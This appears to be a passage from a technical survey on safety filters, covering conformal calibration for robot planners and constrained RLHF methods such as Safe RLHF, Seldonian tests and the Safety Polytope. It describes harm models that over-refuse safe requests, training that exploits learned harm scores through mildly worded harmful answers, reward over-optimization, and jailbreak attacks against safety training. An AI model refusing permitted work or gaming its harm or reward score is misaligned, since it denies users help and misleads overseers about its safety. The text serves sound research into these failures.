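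Calibrating on hazards that the planner itself causes would help. In Kim and colleagues' rice experiment, the spills used for calibration came from the policy under test. But when a filter intervenes and then returns control to the planner, the robot enters states that the unfiltered planner never reached, so the hazards it meets may still differ from those used for calibration.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

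Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, drops the exchangeability assumption. At every step, the method predicts a range for some quantity, observes the result, and adjusts a level a, where a lower a means a wider range:

new a = a + lambda × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 20% and lambda = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 20%.

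This works for any sequence of results, even one chosen by an adversary. If a falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and the next result cannot miss, and if a rises above one, the range becomes empty and the next result must miss. This keeps a from drifting far, so the miss rate after T steps is within 17 / T of the target for these settings. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps, but 28 points after 60 steps, the length of a maze episode, which is too loose to be useful. The bound also allows every miss to fall at the most dangerous moments.

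The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the quantity being predicted. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the method to a learned safety value. Their filter, ACoFi, compares each predicted value with an updated one computed after the next observation. If the predictions have been too optimistic, it raises the threshold that the task policy's actions must pass. In the long run, task actions can lead to a learned safety value below the required minimum on at most a chosen share of steps.

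That bound and the main measure in the experiments both concern the learned value, not true safety. On a simulated car that navigates from images, the learned value was negative on 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold and on 36 with ACoFi at a 20% target. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one. These figures don't measure whether ACoFi reduced collisions.

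In Cao and Bansal's simulation, ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the slippery patch, and the car crashed. The safety value came from training in a world model without the patch, so the predicted and updated values agreed while both were wrong.

Their own filter uses adaptive conformal inference to turn its recent prediction errors into a radius, then checks for danger within that radius of each predicted latent state. They cap the radius because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. They choose the cap by ordinary conformal calibration on recorded trajectories.

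The cap brings back the exchangeability assumption, which Cao and Bansal acknowledge filtering can violate if the calibration trajectories contain no recovery actions. The guarantee is also loose. With the settings for their real robot arm, it holds with 75% probability and allows the error to exceed the radius on up to a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps. The filter's good results on the arm are much stronger evidence for it than this theorem is. For the leaning load, the latent model predicts perfectly, so the error would be zero and the radius would shrink to zero.

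### Calibrating inside the planner

A planner can also allow for calibrated errors while it chooses its actions. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to put an ellipsoid around each predicted next latent state, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The planner computes how these errors could build up over the plan, which widens the planned path into a tube. It then looks for a plan whose whole tube stays in the region a calibrated classifier marks safe.

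To cover a whole plan, the method divides the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. A 20-step plan with a 10% limit gets 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions.

In simulation, the method kept a rope away from an obstacle in all 35 trials, while two versions of the planner without the tube did so in 69% and 78% of trials. On a task with a height limit, the method stayed safe in 94% of trials, compared with 31% and 25% for the two versions without the tube. Even with no failures in the 35 rope trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

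The theorem assumes that prediction errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from varied starts and goals to make this plausible. However, planners tend to favour plans that the model wrongly rates as good, like the shortcut through the glass doors. Their planner stays within the region covered by most of the calibration data, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

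The tube describes only the latent state, so the safety of the real system also depends on the classifier. In the maze, a classifier on the planner's latent state would have no information about the block. Calibration could make the classifier more conservative, but the planner still couldn't determine which square to avoid.

### Testing outcomes instead of features

All these methods calibrate a quantity that the encoder produces. A developer can instead run the finished system and count violations. If 149 independent episodes contain no crash, the crash rate is below 2% with 95% confidence, whatever the encoder does.

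In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas and colleagues built this idea into training algorithms they called Seldonian. A Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to find a candidate policy and the rest to compute a high-confidence bound on how badly the candidate violates the constraint. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no solution. Poor features make a good candidate harder to find, but they don't weaken the test. Researchers have since applied the approach to language models.

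The test data must stay separate from the search. If a developer tests ten candidates on the same episodes and keeps any that pass, one may pass by luck. One correction gives each test a tenth of the permitted error, which raises the number of crash-free episodes required from 149 to 263.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, combine counted violations with learned features. They label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe and fit a barrier that is a linear function of a latent state. With N trajectories, k violations and p adjustable numbers in the barrier, their bound on the violation probability is

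(k + p − 1 + √(2 × (k + p − 1) × ln(1/beta))) / N

where beta is the chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 trajectories, 10 violations, 17 adjustable numbers and beta = 0.05, the bound is 3.8%. The printed formula appears to omit a term, because with no violations and one adjustable number it gives zero however small N is. The standard version gives about 4.2% in this example.

Their method then trains the policy further on situations that a cautious barrier and a generous one classify differently. On a simulated four-legged robot, this narrowed the range for the estimated violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18%. The features still matter, because a poor latent state makes it harder for a linear barrier to separate safe trajectories from unsafe ones. But the violations are real outcomes, so a poor fit should produce a looser bound.

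Outcome tests solve the problem of the planner's unusual actions, because the planner generates the test data. But they must be repeated whenever the planner, the filter or the building changes, and they give no warning before an individual collision. A filter can provide that warning, so the two work well together. In the maze, about 7% of 150 test episodes with the safety encoder ended in contact. If future episodes are like those, the contact rate is below about 11% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require the planner's hazards to be exchangeable with the random ones.

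## Language models trained under a learned harm constraint

Training a chatbot can also be treated as a constrained decision problem. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one response. Nobody can write a formula for harm in text, so developers train a network to score it and keep the average score within a limit. The constraint then applies to the score, which may be wrong.

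### How Safe RLHF sets the limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give responses that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) recast it as a constrained optimization problem. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

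Two networks learn from these judgments. For a prompt x and a response y, one outputs a helpfulness score R(x, y) and the other a harm score C(x, y). If the annotators judged y1 more harmful than y2, the harm model's loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(C(x, y1) − C(x, y2)) − log σ(s1 × C(x, y1)) − log σ(s2 × C(x, y2))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains C to rank responses correctly. The other two train it to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero, so σ(C) works as a predicted probability of harm.

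The language model then learns to

maximize expected R(x, y) subject to expected C(x, y) ≤ tau

The limit tau on the average harm score C was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A Lagrange multiplier, adjusted using the recent average of C, enforces this limit. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to score below zero, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every response.

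When the limit applies to the average score, good responses can offset bad ones, as with the robot's collisions. A score of +8 corresponds to a predicted probability of harm above 99.9%. If one quarter of the responses score +8 and the rest score −8, the average is −4, which satisfies a limit of −3.

Between rounds, the researchers collected new responses from the latest model, added prompts that had broken its safety training, and trained a new harm model. By the end, annotators judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% at the start.

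### The features behind the score

The harm model is LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. So

C(x, y) = w · phi(x, y) + constant

where phi is the network's last hidden vector, with 4,096 numbers. This has the same form as the linear estimates in Coin-Betting Politex, but here training adjusts phi along with w, and nobody has a bound on the largest error over all possible responses.

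A harm model trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of responses and ranked 70% of pairs correctly on held-out data from those rounds. The training data are also noisy, since annotators agreed on only 67% of harmlessness judgments.

The errors can be much larger on other data. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, had experts check a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 of their own test prompts. At least 714 responses were safe, but Safe RLHF's harm model accepted only 94 responses, including 8 harmful ones. It therefore flagged at least 628 safe responses. One was advice to call a locksmith or wait, given to a novelist who had asked how a character could pick a lock.

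These researchers were promoting a rival harm model, but the result was similar on XSTest, an outside set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Safe RLHF's harm model scored 0.07 there, compared with 0.89 for human judgments.

Pandit and colleagues partly blame the ranking term for the false alarms. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could push a safe response's score above zero just because the other responses are safer. But in the loss as Dai and colleagues print it, each comparison includes the safety labels of both responses, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. If the network could set every score freely, and the rankings agreed with the labels, no safe response would score above zero. The false alarms more likely come from unfamiliar prompts or from features that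 depend more on wording than on meaning.

### Learned harm plus model error

Let h(x, y) be the true harm of a response, on the same scale as the learned score. For any policy pi,

true expected harm = (average of C under pi) + (average of h − C under pi)

The constraint limits only the first term. The second term is the harm model's average error on the responses the trained model gives. Training can increase this error by making inaccurately scored responses more common, as with the robot's shortcut through the glass doors.

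For example, suppose a harm model outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, and a chatbot answers risky questions in three ways.

| Response | Learned harm | True harm | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 70% | 40% |
| Openly harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 29% | 0% |
| Harmful answer in mild language | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1% | 60% |

Before training, average learned harm and average true harm are both 0.30, because the mildly worded answers are too rare to affect either average noticeably. The developer sets a limit of 0.05. The helpfulness model gives the mildly worded answers high scores because they contain what the user asked for, so training moves the policy towards them. Average learned harm falls to 0.05 and meets the limit, while average true harm rises to 0.50. The harm model hasn't changed, but its average error has grown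 from less than 0.01 to 0.45. The Lagrange multiplier can't correct this, because it depends only on the learned score.

Most methods also penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The shift in the table requires a KL divergence of about 2.2. If training kept the divergence below 0.1, the share of mildly worded harmful answers could rise from 1% to at most about 8%, and the average error to about 0.06. Safe RLHF penalizes the divergence but doesn't cap it, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh the penalty.

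Not every error grows in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no damage. A constant error can still cause a constraint violation, as with the robot's underestimated collision counts.

### Measured over-optimization

In the standard experiment, researchers train a policy against a proxy score and check its progress with a better one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known result, from 2023. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the better score first rose, roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell.

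Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in more recent models. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's scores then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Claude's scores fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

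The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step reduced the damage, but the final science score, about 53%, was still well below its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) checks a model's answers against correct answers instead of using a second judge. After training on legal questions, the model's answers to 320 held-out questions changed from right to wrong in 141 cases and from wrong to right in only 4. The training reward rose, and the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

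These experiments measured quality and accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about harm. But a harm model's scores are also learned, and training similarly rewards responses that exploit its mistakes, especially when the model wrongly passes responses that score as helpful.

One response is to assume the worst where the score is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this that applies to rewards. For harm, the same formula becomes

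cautious score = beta × log(average of exp(C / beta))

where the average runs over the plausible values of C and beta sets the degree of caution. If two harm models give a response −2 and 4, and beta is 1, the cautious score is 3.3 instead of the plain average of 1. If both models miss the harm in mildly worded answers, the formula changes nothing.

### High-confidence safe RLHF

Even a perfect harm model leaves a statistical problem, since a developer can only estimate the average score from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address it with a Seldonian algorithm, so the language model must pass a held-out test after training. During training, the algorithm enforces a stricter constraint than Safe RLHF does:

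(average of C) + K × (standard deviation of C) ≤ tau

The extra term makes the model more likely to pass the test. K shrinks as the training batches and the test set get larger. With 128 responses per batch, 4,000 test prompts and the paper's settings, K is about 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 6, the model is therefore trained toward an average score about 3 below the limit.

For the test, the algorithm generates a response to each held-out prompt and computes an upper bound on the true average of C:

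(average of C) + t × (standard deviation of C) / √m

where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With a permitted failure probability of 10%, t is about 1.28. Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 6 and the limit is 0. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.08 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, it is 0.57 and the model fails. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever the limit is, so for a negative limit someone has to subtract tau from the scores first.)

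### What the 90% means

Under the theorem, the algorithm has at least a 90% probability of either returning no model or returning one whose average learned harm is within the limit. This probability is over the random data the algorithm receives. It does not mean that 90% of responses are safe, or even that a model that passes the test has a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training always produced models just over the limit, about 10% of them would pass the test by luck, and all of those would violate the constraint.

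The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. With 4,000 prompts this is usually a good approximation, but it can be poor if a few very rare responses have enormous scores. As an alternative, Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the scores. If the scores lie between −30 and 30, the required allowance is about 1.0 instead of 0.12.

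The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Jailbreak prompts disguise a harmful request to get around safety training. Pandit and colleagues' harm model rated 98 of a Safe RLHF model's responses to 120 such prompts as unsafe.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the average of C. A larger test set shrinks the allowance for sampling error towards zero but does not change the average of h − C. The chatbot in the example would pass with four thousand prompts or four million, even though half of its responses to risky questions were harmful.

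Chittepu and colleagues train this harm model using only the ranking term of the loss, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues also use. The ranking term depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. They also can't fix the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A limit of zero on this scale therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

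The algorithm met its harm limit in all 30 trials with a small language model. This rules out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but only as measured by the same harm model used in training. In a more independent check on 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the new method's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties, which is only borderline evidence of an improvement.

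### Controlling the worst responses

A limit on the average score still allows rare but very harmful responses, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of scores. The method sorts the scores of the starting model and the trained model, compares them rank by rank, and requires the improvements to average at least 10. Some versions give more weight to the most harmful responses.

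The constraint as written counts only improvements. In the unweighted version, if the safest 90% of scores each improve by 12, the total is 10.8 and the constraint holds, no matter how much the remaining 10% worsen. The paper reports that deteriorations usually shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint does not require this.

The learned harm model classified 97% of responses as safe for a version that focuses on the worst cases, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. An outside judge found less of a difference on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. It preferred this version in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, with spreads of about 7 points between training runs. Another version did better, at 30% to 21%.

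### Putting trusted labels in the test

The test can cover true harm if human labels of the finished model's responses replace C. In the example, a reviewer who read 100 random responses to risky questions would find about 50 harmful ones, enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 41%. Detecting a large error takes few labels, but showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 responses, none of them harmful.

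A developer can also combine a few labels with many scores, using the same split as before:

estimated true harm = (average of C over many responses) + (average of h − C over the labelled ones)

A few labels are enough when the harm model is accurate, because h − C then varies little. If the model is inaccurate, the second term corrects the estimate, and its spread shows how uncertain the correction is. The labelled responses must be a random sample from the finished model, because the harm model's error on older responses can be much smaller.

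This only works if reviewers recognize harm. A crowdworker may miss a dangerous chemical instruction written in mild language, just as the harm model does, and then the labels have the same error as the score.

Two papers from 2026 use human feedback during training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids fitting a reward model and proves that its algorithms converge to the best permitted policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* aims to keep every policy it runs safe with high probability, including those it runs only to collect feedback. People then have to keep answering questions throughout training. Fitted harm models remain common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its constraint signal from a harm model that Dai and colleagues' group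 released.

### A safe region inside the network

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, leave the language model's weights alone and put the constraint on its internal features. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), takes the hidden vector from one layer and passes it through a small trained encoder to get a feature vector f. The safe region is the set of vectors that satisfy

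phi_k · f ≤ xi_k for every k

Each inequality keeps f on one side of a flat boundary, and together the boundaries enclose a many-sided region called a polytope. SaP learns the encoder, the directions phi_k and the thresholds xi_k from texts labelled safe or unsafe. Before the language model outputs each token (a word or part of a word), SaP checks the inequalities. If one fails, SaP searches for a nearby hidden vector that satisfies them all, and the model continues from that vector.

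In a constrained MDP whose true costs are linear in known features, any policy whose feature averages are a mixture of those of safe policies is also safe. Chen and colleagues adapt this result to language models by replacing the assumption of known features with the hypothesis that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in their hidden vectors. There is evidence for this hypothesis, but it holds only approximately, so the result does not carry over as a guarantee.

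They tested SaP against nine ways of attacking a model's safety training.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed. However, the training data for each model included examples of the three most effective attacks, so the averages partly measure performance on familiar kinds of attack. Under many attacks, SaP also made the output incoherent, especially with Ministral-8B. Incoherent responses may be harmless, but they are useless, and MMLU scores don't measure this problem.

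The incoherence may arise because SaP searches for the nearest hidden vector within the learned boundaries, which may be unlike any that ordinary text produces. A more accurate classifier did not solve this. On Llama2-7B, a standard neural network classified 97% of test examples correctly, compared with 91% for the polytope, but it was worse at steering the model away from harmful responses.

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, simplified the region with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden vector so that only a few features are active at a time. On a nine-billion-parameter model, two boundaries per category worked best for 12 of 14 kinds of harm, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. Results were more mixed on a smaller model, where accuracy for the child-abuse category was 83%, compared with 93% for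 the best ordinary polytope.

Uehara and colleagues tested only classification, on data similar to the training data. They did not test attacks, in which someone searches for harmful text that the boundaries accept.
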